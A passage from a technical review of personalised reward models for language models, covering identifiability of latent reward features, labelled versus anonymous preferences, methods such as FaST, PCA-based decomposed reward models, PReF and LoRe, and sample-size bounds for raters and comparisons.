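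The division of weights into a population part w̄ and personal deviations δ_u also needs a convention, because adding a vector to w̄ and subtracting it from every δ_u changes no prediction. The penalties on the two parts determine the split. At the best fit, the average deviation equals w̄ times the ratio of the population penalty to the personal one. Eldagla and colleagues report tuned values of 0.01 for the population penalty and 10 for the personal one, so the average deviation is a thousandth of w̄, and w̄ is very nearly the average user's weights.

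### Constraints that settle the features

R contains K² numbers, or 64 in a model with eight features. A developer who wants a unique set of features has to add assumptions that determine all of these numbers.

Penalties on size only partly determine the features and weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that either the features or the weights tended to become very large during training, so they added a penalty on the squared size of the user weights. Without it, their results varied more between training runs. In theory, a penalty on the weights alone has no best solution, since halving the weights and doubling the features always lowers it, so something else has to limit the features. Penalising both fixes the scale but still allows every rotation, because rotating the features and weights doesn't change their lengths. Ana's weights, for example, have length √5 in both columns of the table.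 With eight features, 28 of the 64 numbers remain free.

Requiring orthogonality can rule out the rotations. The developer scales the features so that their differences are uncorrelated across pairs and have equal variance, then rotates them until the weights are uncorrelated across users. This fixes the features, up to their order and sign, as long as users' weights are larger on average on some features than on others. But the resulting features depend on who the raters are. Suppose brevity and formality already have uncorrelated differences of equal variance. If half the raters are like Ana and half like Chloe, the method returns brevity and formality. If raters like David replace those like Chloe, the main feature becomes 0.85 × brevity − 0.53 × formality.

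Another option is to assume that each user cares about only a few features, and to look for the set that gives the most zero weights. If many raters resemble David, who cares about one thing, this can recover the features they have in mind. It fails for a population made up of Ana, Ben and Chloe. The features "2 × brevity − formality" and "2 × brevity + formality" leave each of the three with a single non-zero weight, so the method prefers them to brevity and formality, even though they describe types of people rather than qualities of text. Eldagla and colleagues suggest encouraging sparsity in future work, hoping that the learned features will match concepts people can name.

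A developer can also anchor the model to named features, for instance by counting words to score brevity. K independent anchors fully determine R. Anchoring only one feature doesn't fix the weight on that feature, as the change in Ana's weight from 2 to 3 shows. The anchors also have to cover everything users care about.

Qualities less tangible than length are harder to anchor. Eldagla and colleagues defined concepts such as "confidence" by having a language model write pairs of responses that differ only in that respect, then averaging the differences between their embeddings (lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text). They repeated this for six concepts with the same prompts but a different language model, and the two versions of a concept had an average cosine of only 0.67. For "repetition" the cosine was −0.25, so the two versions were roughly perpendicular and pointed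 slightly away from each other. Versions computed from two halves of one model's text agreed far better, with a cosine of about 0.95, so too little text can't explain the gap. Concepts with different names can also overlap. "Safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, which would make it very hard to estimate separate weights for them.

### Do non-negative weights settle the features?

Because Bose and colleagues use non-negative weights that sum to one, each user's reward is a weighted average of the K features. Geometrically, the features are the corners of a simplex (a triangle when K = 3), and every user is a point inside it. This rules out most choices of R, since they would make some user's weights negative, but it may not be enough to determine the features.

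The trouble is that a larger simplex can always replace a smaller one. Take brevity and formality as the two features, with one user at (0.9, 0.1) and another at (0.3, 0.7). Move the corners outwards:

C = 1.5 × brevity − 0.5 × formality
D = −0.5 × brevity + 1.5 × formality

The users' weights on C and D are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). These weights are non-negative, sum to one and give the same rewards as before, but C now penalises formality. With K features, stretching the simplex about its centre to t times its size changes each weight w_k to w_k/t + (1 − 1/t)/K, which is still non-negative. So when there are two or more features, the constraint alone never identifies them, whatever the users' weights are.

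Non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits a table into two smaller tables with no negative entries, can have a unique answer. Suppose that every feature has some user who cares about nothing else and some item that scores on nothing else. The users' weights then stay non-negative only if R⁻¹ has no negative entries, and the items' scores stay non-negative only if R has none. Both conditions hold only if R just reorders and rescales the features. LoRe constrains the weights but lets features take either sign, so only the condition on R⁻¹ applies and its answer isn't unique. A developer could add a rule that picks the smallest simplex containing all the users. This rule recovers the true corners if every feature has a user who cares about nothing else, but otherwise it may not.

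Requiring the weights to sum to 1 also limits how users can differ. With two features, a user's reward is feature 2 plus w₁ times the difference (feature 1 minus feature 2), so users differ only in w₁. In general, K features allow users to differ along K − 1 dimensions. With one feature, every user's weight is 1, so all users have the same reward.

This is why LoRe scored only 51% with one feature in the synthetic test of Eldagla and colleagues, while signed weights scored 89%. The artificial users held opposite preferences on 37% of the response pairs, and a single reward direction fitted to everyone was right only 52% of the time on one split of the data. But the test is close to a worst case for LoRe. A signed model with one feature can only divide users into two groups that disagree on every pair, so the artificial users must have been close to that pattern for it to reach 89%.

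A model with only nonnegative weights needs at most one more feature than a model with signed weights to represent the same users, because any bounded set of signed weights in K dimensions fits inside a simplex with K + 1 corners. If the signed model has eight features, nine are enough for the nonnegative one, although a training method may still fit the two models differently.

### Raters must differ from each other

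Suppose all the raters are like Ana or Ben. Their choices can reveal only one feature, 2 × brevity − formality, which has a positive weight for Ana and a negative one for Ben. A model with K = 1 fits both perfectly. David wants formality and doesn't mind about length, so no weight on that feature describes him. Recruiting more raters like Ana or Ben wouldn't help, because a developer can learn K features only from raters whose weights span K dimensions. The pairs shown to one user must also span K dimensions.

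Chloe would supply the missing dimension even though she agrees with Ana about brevity. The raters' views can overlap, as long as none is a combination of the others.

### Something must link the comparisons of different raters

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that the data don't determine the features unless several people judge the same pair of responses. Most available datasets lack this overlap, including PRISM, a collection of feedback on language models from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. To use PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues had language models simulate users and add judgements until each prompt had 50.

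This argument is correct if the developer treats every pair as a separate item with K unknown feature differences. Suppose only one rater judges each pair. A model with one feature and a weight of 1 for everybody can then fit any set of choices, because each pair's feature difference can be set to match its rater's choices. The developer therefore can't tell from the data whether any raters disagree. Even if the developer knew all the raters' weights, working out a pair's K feature differences would take judgements from K raters with linearly independent weights.

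Computing features from text also links raters who judge different pairs. In the simplest version of LoRe, the features are a linear function of an embedding, φ(x,y) = Ae(x,y), where e(x,y) has D entries and A is a learned K×D matrix. Every rater's choices provide evidence about A. In principle, if a rater judges D pairs with linearly independent embedding differences, their choices alone determine their reward direction. K such raters with linearly independent weights then determine the space that the features span, even if no two of them judge the same pair.

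D is large (4,096 in the experiments of Eldagla and colleagues), but sharing features across raters leaves fewer numbers to determine. With N raters and K features, there are K(N + D) − K², compared with ND for a separate model per rater. For 1,000 raters and eight features, that is about 41 numbers per rater instead of 4,096.

An experiment by Eldagla and colleagues suggests that this link can work on PRISM's pairs. They kept the embeddings of the real responses but replaced part of the preferences with an artificial one, which pointed in opposite directions for two groups of users. Rewards fitted to individual users then predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single reward fitted to everybody. This shows that overlap isn't always necessary. It doesn't show that PRISM's data are sufficient for subtler preferences, because the artificial preference was strong and exactly linear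 in the embedding.

Having raters share some prompts matters more when a flexible neural network computes the features and raters otherwise see different kinds of prompt. Suppose Ana only asks for emails and picks short replies, while Ben only asks about history and picks long ones. They may have opposite tastes, or they may both prefer short emails and long history answers. One reward with a prompt-dependent feature, shared by both users, would fit their choices as well as opposite tastes would. More email choices from Ana and more history choices from Ben wouldn't distinguish these explanations, but Ana's choices on a few history questions would.

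Eldagla and colleagues faced a similar problem with their artificial users. If each user judged only responses written for that user, a single reward could fit everyone by detecting whom each response was written for, so they had all 60 users judge the same pool of 1,200 responses. PReF's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, but some overlap in prompts, if not in exact pairs, protects against mistaking differences between prompts for differences between people.

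### What is lost without rater identities

All of this assumes that the developer knows which choices came from the same rater. If every choice instead comes from a different, anonymous person, the developer sees only the average choice probability, E[σ(w·Δφ)], where E averages over the population.

In the earlier example, equal numbers of choices from Ana and Ben cancelled out. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that no selection of pairs prevents this, even when the features are known. If half the users have weights β and half have −β, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody had any preferences.

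This can also happen when the population is unevenly divided. Suppose 60% of users are like Ana and 40% are like Ben, and let p be the probability that Ana picks the first reply. The first reply's share of the vote is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p. If instead 20% of users are like Ana and the other 80% have no preferences, the share is 0.2p + 0.8 × 0.5, which is also 0.4 + 0.2p. The two populations therefore produce the same vote shares on every pair, even though only the first has a large minority that wants the opposite of what the majority wants.

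The logistic function's expansion around zero shows exactly what is missing:

E[σ(w·Δφ)] = 1/2 + E[w·Δφ]/4 − E[(w·Δφ)³]/48 + …

Only odd powers appear. The term E[(w·Δφ)²], which depends on how much tastes vary, never does.

Even the average reward is hard to recover, because a vote share mixes how many people prefer a reply with how strongly they prefer it. If half the users have a reward difference of 3 and half have −1, the average difference is 1 and the first reply gets 61% of the vote. It also gets 61% if everybody has a difference of 0.45. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states that, in general, anonymous preferences can't reveal the expected reward. If the features are known and the reward is linear in them, choices between replies with tiny feature differences can in principle reveal the average weights, because the first term of the expansion then dominates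 and contains those averages. But each such choice is almost a coin flip, so the estimate would need a huge number of choices.

### Linking two answers from the same person

An anonymous label for each rater is enough to restore the link between answers from the same person. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) analyses the simplest case, in which a person judges the same pair of replies twice. For each user u, let m_u be the probability of picking the first reply minus the probability of picking the second. Two different people disagree more often than one person disagrees with themselves, and the difference between the two rates is exactly half the variance of m_u across people.

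If half the population chooses like Ana and half like Ben, m_u is 0.64 for the first group and −0.64 for the second on the pair where Ana picks the briefer reply 82% of the time. Two random people disagree half the time, while one person asked twice gives different answers only 30% of the time. In a population of indifferent people, both figures would be 50%. The formula assumes that the two answers are independent. If people remember their earlier answer and repeat it, disagreement will look more persistent than it is.

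Repeated judgements don't show whether people have any preference. When a form forces a choice, people with no preference may choose at random, and Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer must let people abstain to measure how often this happens. Their experiments use only synthetic data.

In a linear model, two answers from the same person about different pairs also provide information about the distribution of weights. When the feature differences Δφ₁ and Δφ₂ are small, the covariance between the answers reveals E[(w·Δφ₁)(w·Δφ₂)], an even term of the kind that single anonymous choices leave out. This term shows, for example, whether people who like brevity also tend to dislike formality. Extending the expansion to higher powers recovers all the remaining even terms. In principle, then, two labelled choices per person are enough to identify the distribution of weights, if the features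 are known and vary continuously around zero and the distribution has well-behaved moments.

### Asking for the best of three

Offering three replies instead of two can make it possible to identify the distribution of tastes from a single anonymous choice per person. Suppose three replies score 1, 0 and −1 on a single feature, and half the users have a weight of 2 and half have −2. The high and low replies each get 44% of the choices and the middle one gets 12%, because each user usually picks the end they prefer. Indifferent users would pick each reply a third of the time. With only two replies, both populations would split evenly, so their choices would not distinguish them.

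The general theorem comes from economics. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that choices determine the distribution of weights in mixed logit without any assumption about its shape. Chidambaram and colleagues set out what this requires of an assistant's data:

- Each choice is between at least three replies.
- The features are known and can take any values in some region around zero.
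- The moments of the weights don't grow too quickly, which holds for the normal distribution and most other common ones.
- The weights are independent of the features of the replies that each user sees.

Independence may be the hardest condition to meet in a deployed assistant. It fails if people with different tastes ask different kinds of questions, or if the assistant already tailors its replies.

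The advantage of three options doesn't depend on logistic noise. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) study a fixed set of items whose rewards vary across people according to a normal distribution, with correlations between items. For example, somebody who likes one brief reply would also tend to like another. With three items, pairwise choices give three probabilities, but the model has four unknowns even after its scale and origin are fixed. With three or more items, infinitely many sets of parameter values fit the pairwise data, while only one fits best-of-three choices.

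Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, and a clustering method trained a separate language model for each type. Moving from two options to three raised accuracy from 52% to 58% for one of the opposed types and from 55% to 58% for the other, but lowered it from 65% to 63% for the third type. Models trained with the true type labels scored between 71% and 77%. A choice among three options also carries more information than a choice between two, which may also explain part of the gain.

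Their conclusion that binary comparisons are fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse preferences applies only when each person gives a single answer. They acknowledge that many varied binary choices from one user identify that user's weights, but object that more features require more choices, and they expect the number of features to be very high. This objection does not apply to a linear latent-preference model if K, its number of features, is small. With eight features, each user must compare at least eight varied pairs, once other raters' choices have determined the features.

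Anonymous three-way choices also have two limits for a developer who wants to personalise an assistant. First, if the features are unknown, any R still gives an equivalent distribution of weights. Second, the distribution describes only the population, so a developer who learns that 40% of users dislike formality still needs several of Ana's own choices to find out whether she is one of them.

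## Where the reward features come from

A developer can get reward features by listing criteria and having a language model score responses on them, by extracting them from the embeddings of an existing network, or by learning them and the raters' weights together from the raters' choices. These methods need different data, leave out different criteria, and differ in whether anyone can interpret a user's weights.

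### Criteria that a language model proposes and scores

Naming the criteria in advance settles what each feature should measure, so the developer doesn't have to choose among endless equivalent sets of features. Compositional preference models, which Go and colleagues presented in 2024, require the developer to supply the list of criteria. For each new text, they prompt a language model once per criterion and read a score from the text it generates. Logistic regression then combines the scores.

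Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, automated the list as well. They start with a questionnaire of fewer than 100 prompts, each with several possible responses, and put the same questionnaire to every user. The method then has three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the prompts and responses and proposes 20 criteria on which the responses differ. For each criterion it writes a question, such as how much humour an explanation contains, and describes the lowest and highest scores. It doesn't see anybody's choices.
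2. A smaller language model scores every response from 1 to 5 on every criterion. The feature is the average of the five scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. If the model gives 45% to a score of 3 and 55% to a score of 4, the feature is 3.55.
3. The developer fits one weight per criterion to a user's choices.

The averaging in step 2 matters because whole-number scores often tie, and a tie gives no information about a criterion's weight. When Thonet and colleagues used only the most probable score, accuracy on new prompts fell by 2 to 9 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the scoring model.

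In step 3 the user picks one response out of three or four, so the choice rule is McFadden's multinomial logit. For a user with weights w, the loss on one answer is

−w·φ(chosen) + log Σ_k exp(w·φ_k),

where the sum runs over all the responses on offer. The first term is linear in w and the second is convex, so the problem has no false minima in which a fitting method could get stuck. Once the scores existed, fitting the weights of eight users took about seven seconds on an ordinary processor. Fine-tuning a full reward model for each of them took about 50 minutes on a powerful graphics chip.

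Thonet and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. In one, ten fantasy characters each choose between three actions in 129 situations. In the other, eight users choose between four answers to each of 100 questions. With Phi-4-Mini as the scoring model, the 20 weights predicted 69% of choices on new prompts in the first dataset and 75% in the second, compared with 33% and 25% for guessing. Reward models fine-tuned separately for each user matched at least 96% of the choices they were trained on, but predicted only 64% and 72% of the new ones. A full network can memorise a user's answers to the 64 or 50 training prompts, which 20 weights mostly can't do.

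However, all the users are simulated. GPT-4o wrote the responses, made the choices on the users' behalf and proposed the criteria. Its criteria may fit its own choices better than they would fit people's choices.

Even under these conditions, none of GPT-4o's 20 criteria measures length, although the eight users in the second dataset differ in whether they want concise or detailed answers. They also differ in whether they want simple or expert answers, and funny or impersonal ones. The criterion closest to length, "precision", measures how precise and detailed an explanation is. Three other criteria measure how far an answer concerns biology, machinery or evolution. This depends mostly on the question, so it largely cancels out when answers to the same question are compared. For a user who wanted simple, short and funny answers, the weights on these three criteria were all below 0.1 in absolute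 value, compared with 0.41 for humour.

Asking for a longer list of 40 criteria didn't improve accuracy, which stayed at 69% and 75%. A new list of 20, which GPT-4o wrote from a different sample of prompts, gave 67% and 73%.

### Directions extracted from an embedding

A reward model usually ends with a linear layer, which multiplies each entry of a text's embedding by a weight and adds the results. The entries are therefore reward features, but there are thousands of them, far too many to learn a weight for each from a few answers. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, reduce the number without further training and call the result a decomposed reward model.

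Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. For each of about 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models, Luo and colleagues subtracted the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. PCA on these differences gives 2,048 or 4,096 directions, depending on the network. Each direction v gives a feature, φ(x,y) = v·e(x,y), where e is the embedding. The experiments use the 100 directions with the most variation. The method doesn't require information about who made each comparison.

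Their argument for PCA starts from the usual loss for a single reward direction w, with a penalty λ‖w‖². They shift the differences so that their average is zero, assume that rewards are small, and approximate 1 − σ(w·z) by 1/2 + c(w·z). Setting the gradient to zero then gives

Σw = (2λ/c)w,

where Σ is the average of zzᵀ. This is the equation that principal components satisfy. But the logistic function falls short of 1 by less as the reward difference grows, so c is negative. Its value is −1/4, which turns the equation into Σw = −8λw. Since Σ has no negative eigenvalues and λ is positive, the only solution is w = 0. The shift has removed the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which is the evidence about what people prefer on the whole. Luo and colleagues describe the connection between PCA and preference learning as approximate, but their derivation doesn't establish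 even that.

PCA makes almost no use of the choices. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a pair changes z to −z, which leaves zzᵀ the same. The labels can affect the components only through the average of z, which PCA normally subtracts. The components therefore describe how responses differ, whether or not users care about those differences. If responses vary a lot in their use of bullet points and little in tact, bullet points will rank near the top and tact near the bottom, even for users who care only about tact. The signs of the components are also arbitrary, so a developer has to consider each direction and its opposite.

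The directions can still be useful features. Luo and colleagues tested them on preferences for five attributes of text, including humour and scientific rigour. For each attribute, five example comparisons set the weights on the 100 directions, and the rest of the comparisons tested them. The table gives average accuracy alongside two alternatives, a single direction trained on the original comparisons and 100 random directions weighted in the same way:

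| Network supplying the embedding | One trained direction | Random directions (better version) | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B reward model | 71% | 85% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B, not a reward model | 75% | 63% | 80% |

On the smallest network, random directions account for about 70% of the improvement over the single direction, so most of the gain comes from fitting weights to examples of the attribute rather than from PCA. PCA matters more on the other two networks. For the third, the paper's text reports a 26% improvement over the trained direction, but its results show 26% over random directions and 7% over the trained one. Each "user" in this test is an attribute with many consistent examples. Real people's preferences are weaker and more mixed, so the test shows that the directions can express attributes, but not that they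 describe individual tastes.

### Features fitted together with the raters' weights

The reward-feature model, LoRe and PReF learn the features from the choices themselves. The input is a set of comparisons with rater labels. Training adjusts the shared features and every rater's weights together, so as to minimise

Σ −log σ(w_u·Δφ),

where the sum covers all comparisons and Δφ is the feature difference between the chosen response and the rejected one. The logistic function has to be inside the logarithm, because a reward difference can be negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Developers then discard the raters' weights, or keep them to serve those raters, and freeze the features for use with new people.

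Barreto and colleagues fit this loss as part of ordinary RLHF training. Bose and colleagues add their constraint on the weights and average the loss over each rater's comparisons before summing across raters. A rater with five comparisons then counts as much as one with 500. This stops prolific raters from dominating the features, but it also gives each of the first rater's comparisons 100 times the influence of each of the second's.

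The experiments use the simplest version of LoRe, in which training adjusts only the matrix that turns a frozen 4,096-entry embedding into features. With eight features, the matrix contains 32,768 numbers, few enough to learn from modest data. However, a criterion can become a feature only if it is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. Bose and colleagues also describe two more flexible versions, one that adds a small neural network on top of the embedding and one that allows limited changes to earlier layers of the network that produces the embedding.

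LoRe tests the procedure on 1,000 artificial users whose rewards were weighted sums of ten existing reward models. With 45 comparisons per user, it predicted 94% of those users' choices on new prompts, compared with 86% for a single reward. This was the most favourable setting, where most users closely followed one of the ten models. When the users' weights were more even, the figures were 96% and 93%. The artificial users satisfy LoRe's constraint and never make mistakes, so the result shows that training can work when LoRe's main assumptions are true.

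### Why the joint problem is hard

Finding the raters' weights is a convex problem when the features are fixed, and so is finding LoRe's matrix when the weights are fixed. Finding both at once isn't convex, because the reward multiplies them together.

The loss is not jointly convex in the rater weights and the features, as an example with one rater, one pair of replies and one feature shows. Let w be the rater's weight and d the feature difference between the replies. If she picks the first reply, the loss is −log σ(wd). It is 0.31 both at w = d = 1 and at w = d = −1, because the product wd is the same. At the midpoint, w = d = 0, the loss is 0.69, but a convex loss is never higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

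LoRe still has this problem, even though its constraint rules out negative weights. Swapping two features, along with their weights, gives a second solution that predicts the same choices. If LoRe has only two features, averaging these solutions makes the two features identical, so every user gets the same reward function.

Training can stall between equivalent solutions, even though any of them would do. Suppose Ana and Ben start with the same weight on a feature, the feature difference on some pair starts at zero, and they make opposite choices. Ana's choice pushes the difference up and Ben's pushes it down, so the two cancel and the difference stays at zero. Their weights also stay equal, because weights have no effect on a pair whose feature difference is zero. The model therefore treats Ana and Ben as having no preference, although their tastes are opposite. Random starting values break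 the tie, but differently in each training run, so the quality of the result can depend on luck.

For a fixed catalogue of items, Lu and Negahban avoided the non-convex problem by estimating the whole table of rewards directly, with a convex penalty that favours low rank. An assistant needs features that work on new text, so Shenfeld and colleagues kept the non-convex problem and looked for a better starting point for the optimisation.

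### PReF's training procedure

PReF starts with a table that has a row for each rater and a column for each pair of responses. An entry is 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 if they chose the second. Here is such a table for three of the users from earlier examples, with the feature differences in brackets:

| | Pair 1 (1, 0) | Pair 2 (0, 1) | Pair 3 (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
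| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The developer knows the entries but not the feature differences. Training then goes through four steps.

1. **Decompose the table.** Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the table as a product USVᵀ, in which U describes the raters, V describes the pairs and the diagonal matrix S gives the importance of each component. PReF keeps the K largest components. If the table is complete, no other table of rank K is closer to it in squared error, and the answer doesn't depend on a starting guess.
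2. **Split the result.** The rows of US^(1/2) become the raters' starting weights, and the columns of S^(1/2)Vᵀ become the starting feature differences of the pairs.
3. **Train a network to reproduce the feature differences.** Until this step, the K numbers for a pair are just attached to that pair. The network computes features from the text of a prompt and response, so it can also score new text. Shenfeld and colleagues used a version of the language model Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters.
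4. **Refine everything together.** Starting from these values, gradient steps adjust the network and the raters' weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss includes the penalty on large weights described earlier, with a coefficient of 0.02.

Step 4 is necessary because the SVD treats yes-or-no answers as probabilities. In the small table, pairs 1 and 3 have identical columns, so they get identical starting feature differences, although pair 3 also differs in formality. The likelihood can separate them once there are more raters, including some who care mainly about formality.

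Coding the answers as 1 and 0 also distorts the starting weights. Chloe's row is the sum of Ana's and Ben's, so her starting weights are the sum of theirs. But Ana and Ben have opposite tastes, so their true weights sum to zero, which would describe somebody with no preferences. Subtracting a half from every entry before the SVD would correct this, because Ben's row would then be the exact opposite of Ana's. It would also make zero a sensible value for pairs that a rater never saw. There can be many of these. In PReF's augmented version of PRISM, only about 3% of the table is filled, and the published procedure allows an approximate SVD for such sparse tables.

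### What the ablations found

Shenfeld and colleagues removed the SVD start and the penalty in turn, each time training ten models on the same data with different random seeds. Removing either one made results vary more between runs. Removing the SVD start had a large effect, especially when the features were used for new users. A new user's weights can only combine the features learned in training, so fitting those weights can't fix features from a bad run.

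They also varied K on PRISM, giving each new user a budget of 40 answers. Predictions improved as K rose to about six and gained little after that. In the SVD of the rater-by-pair table, the importance of the components also stops falling steeply at about the sixth. A developer could therefore estimate K from the SVD without training a model for every candidate value.

This method is useful, but six is weak evidence about how many criteria people have. GPT-4o made these choices while playing people described in short PRISM profiles, and its choices may vary in fewer ways between roles than real people's do. The best K also depends on how many answers a developer can collect from each user, because every added feature is another weight to estimate. A developer who can ask only ten questions may do better with fewer than six features, while one with hundreds of answers per user may be able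 to use more.

### Labelling learned features

A feature from PCA or joint training has no name. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 name PReF's features, using a dataset of 84 artificial users. Each user had two traits from a list of 14, such as a liking for formal or for concise replies. The researchers scored all the responses, ran PCA on the scores and took the responses at the two ends of each component. GPT-4 then described the main property separating the two groups, and a second prompt shortened the description to a contrast. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which resemble some of the traits used to generate the data.

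It is encouraging that some known traits reappeared, but others did not, and two aspects of the method make the labels look more certain than they are. GPT-4 had to name the one key property that best separated the groups, so it would give a single name even to a component that mixed several properties. The labels also describe the principal components of the features, not the features as trained. PCA selects one of many equivalent sets of features based on how the responses in the dataset vary, so a different set of responses could produce different axes and names from the same model.

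Luo and colleagues matched directions to attributes by accuracy instead. On the Gemma 2B reward model, direction 9 agreed with 96% of the comparisons about humour. It was also joint best on user-friendliness, at 80%, so it may measure something the two have in common, such as an informal tone, rather than humour itself. Picking the best of 100 directions on the test data exaggerates such figures. With 80 comparisons, the best of 100 independent sets of random guesses would still be right about 64% of the time, though chance can't explain 96%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine the directions one by one, and that some could reflect harmful preferences.

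Features named in advance have a similar problem, because the score may not match the name. One of the fantasy characters in FaST's data is Grog, a barbarian who acts on impulse and loves battle. Most of his fitted weights make sense: 0.26 on direct action, −0.18 on caution and −0.21 on self-preservation. But his largest weight, 0.35, is on "risk assessment", defined as evaluating or reducing danger, so someone who read only the weights would conclude that he is careful about danger. The scoring model may have given high scores to risky actions, or the criterion may overlap with others so much that its weight means little on its own.

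The scores also depend on which model produces them. With the same 20 names, replacing Phi-4-Mini with Llama 3.2 lowered accuracy from 69% to 64% for the fantasy characters and from 75% to 71% for the other users. The concepts that Eldagla and colleagues defined by examples also depended on which language model wrote the examples.

A developer can test a label by asking people to use it to predict which of two new responses will score higher on the feature. Another test is to rewrite a response so that only the named property changes, then check that the feature's score changes and the other features' scores don't. A label that passes both tests is safe enough to show to users. Until then, it is a guess about what the feature measures, and the model's predictions don't depend on it.

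### What each source needs and what it can miss

| Source of features | Data needed to build them | Meaning of a weight | Criteria it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named criteria (FaST) | Prompts and responses, no choices | Readable if the scores match the names | Anything not on the list |
| Principal components (decomposed reward models) | Many pairs of responses | Unknown until someone labels the component | Those on which responses vary little, and anything missing from the embedding |
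| Joint fitting (PReF, LoRe, reward-feature models) | Comparisons labelled by rater | Unknown until someone labels the feature | Those on which the raters' weights don't vary separately |

Named criteria are the practical choice for a developer who has no raters. They also let users see what the assistant has inferred about them and switch off any criterion they object to, which Thonet and colleagues count as a safeguard against manipulation. But scoring takes more computation, because each new response needs a separate pass through the scoring model for every criterion (20 passes in FaST), while a learned network produces all its features in one pass.

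Computing principal components also requires no raters. Keeping all 4,096 components would preserve everything in the embedding, but the features would then be the original embedding in rotated coordinates, and each user would again have 4,096 weights. A developer can reduce the number of weights only by dropping components, and the rule for choosing which to drop doesn't depend on what users care about.

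Joint fitting is the only one of these approaches that selects features because they explain people's choices, so its features depend on the raters. If every rater who values brevity also values plain words to the same degree, joint fitting can't separate the two, whereas a language model asked for a list of criteria might well list them separately.

None of these papers tests all three sources on the same people's choices, so they don't show which source predicts best. Luo and colleagues compare principal components with random directions and trained reward models. Thonet and colleagues compare named criteria with fine-tuned reward models and prompting. Two papers, by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Bose and colleagues, compare joint fitting against a single reward and against other ways of representing users.

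A developer can combine sources of features to find missing criteria. One method is to add a learned feature to a list of named ones and check whether held-out accuracy improves, as Katz and colleagues did for driving. An improvement can show that the list was incomplete.

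## How many raters and comparisons the model needs

A developer who uses joint fitting must decide how many raters to recruit and how many comparisons to ask of each. Every comparison helps to estimate the shared features, but only a person's own answers help to estimate that person's weights. The theorems on sample size disagree mainly because they treat these two estimation tasks differently.

### A bound that favours more raters

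Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a model's average loss on its training comparisons and its average loss over the whole population. They assume that m raters, drawn at random from the population, judge n pairs each. The loss on a comparison is the same negative log-probability as in joint fitting, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a model chosen before anyone looks at the data, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

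(1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

V_within is the variance of the loss across one user's comparisons, averaged over users. V_between is the variance across users of each user's average loss. Both measure how unevenly the model predicts, not how much people disagree. If the model predicts Ana and Ben equally well, their opposite tastes add nothing to V_between.

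One rater's comparisons all reflect the same person, so the proof treats each rater's average loss over n comparisons as a single observation with variance V_within/n + V_between. Averaging over m raters divides both terms by m. More comparisons per rater therefore reduce only the within-user term, while more raters reduce both.

Take a budget of 10,000 comparisons, 95% confidence, and assumed variances of 0.05 within users and 0.02 between them:

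| Raters | Comparisons each | Variance of one rater's average loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.0205 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.007 |

With 100 raters, even unlimited comparisons from each would lower the bound only from 0.0531 to 0.0526. Whether 0.053 is large depends on the cap. If the loss is capped at 5, a bound of 0.053 corresponds to 0.27 on the ordinary logarithmic scale, where a coin-flip prediction has a loss of 0.69.

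*MixDPO*, a 2026 paper, reports about 115 raters for Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies, over 1,500 for the PRISM dataset and 3,196 for Community Alignment. With the same assumed variances and unlimited comparisons per rater, the bounds would be 0.048, 0.011 and 0.007 respectively. Anthropic's dataset lacks rater labels, so a developer can't use it to fit individual weights.

### Why one comparison per rater is not enough

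For a fixed budget, the bound is smallest when n = 1, so Barreto and colleagues suggest sampling as many raters as there are comparisons, though they accept that this may not be feasible. They specify sampling with replacement, so the same person can be drawn more than once. With 10,000 draws, a population of 100 people would give about 100 answers each, while in a population of millions nearly every draw would be a new person who answers once.

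Joint fitting fails when each rater gives only one answer. Because each rater has their own weights, almost any set of features can fit these answers nearly perfectly, so the training loss is about the same for all of those sets. A penalty on large weights would favour some sets over others, but one answer still wouldn't be enough to determine a rater's K weights.

The bound doesn't account for this problem because it applies to a model fixed in advance. For a model selected by training, Barreto and colleagues prove a second bound, in which g becomes ln(2M/δ), where M is the number of models needed to approximate every candidate to a chosen accuracy. In many settings, the logarithm keeps this term small even for large classes of models. But when every rater has K free weights, ln M grows roughly in proportion to the number of raters, which cancels the benefit of dividing by m.

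They also derive a more explicit bound for logistic regression on concatenated embeddings of the user, the prompt and the responses. This bound is of little use here because, if the embeddings are simply placed end to end, a weighted sum of their entries contains no product of a user entry and a response entry. The user's embedding can then shift the prediction towards the response listed first, but it can't change which qualities make a response attractive.

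To extend the bound to new users, Barreto and colleagues make adaptation part of the model. Before each prediction, the model draws a fresh set of the person's answers and fits the weights to them. The weights are then no longer free parameters, so only the features count towards M. If developers train the model this way, the bound covers its error after adaptation. But in their experiments, Barreto and colleagues fit the raters' weights as free parameters, so the bound doesn't apply to the models they tested.

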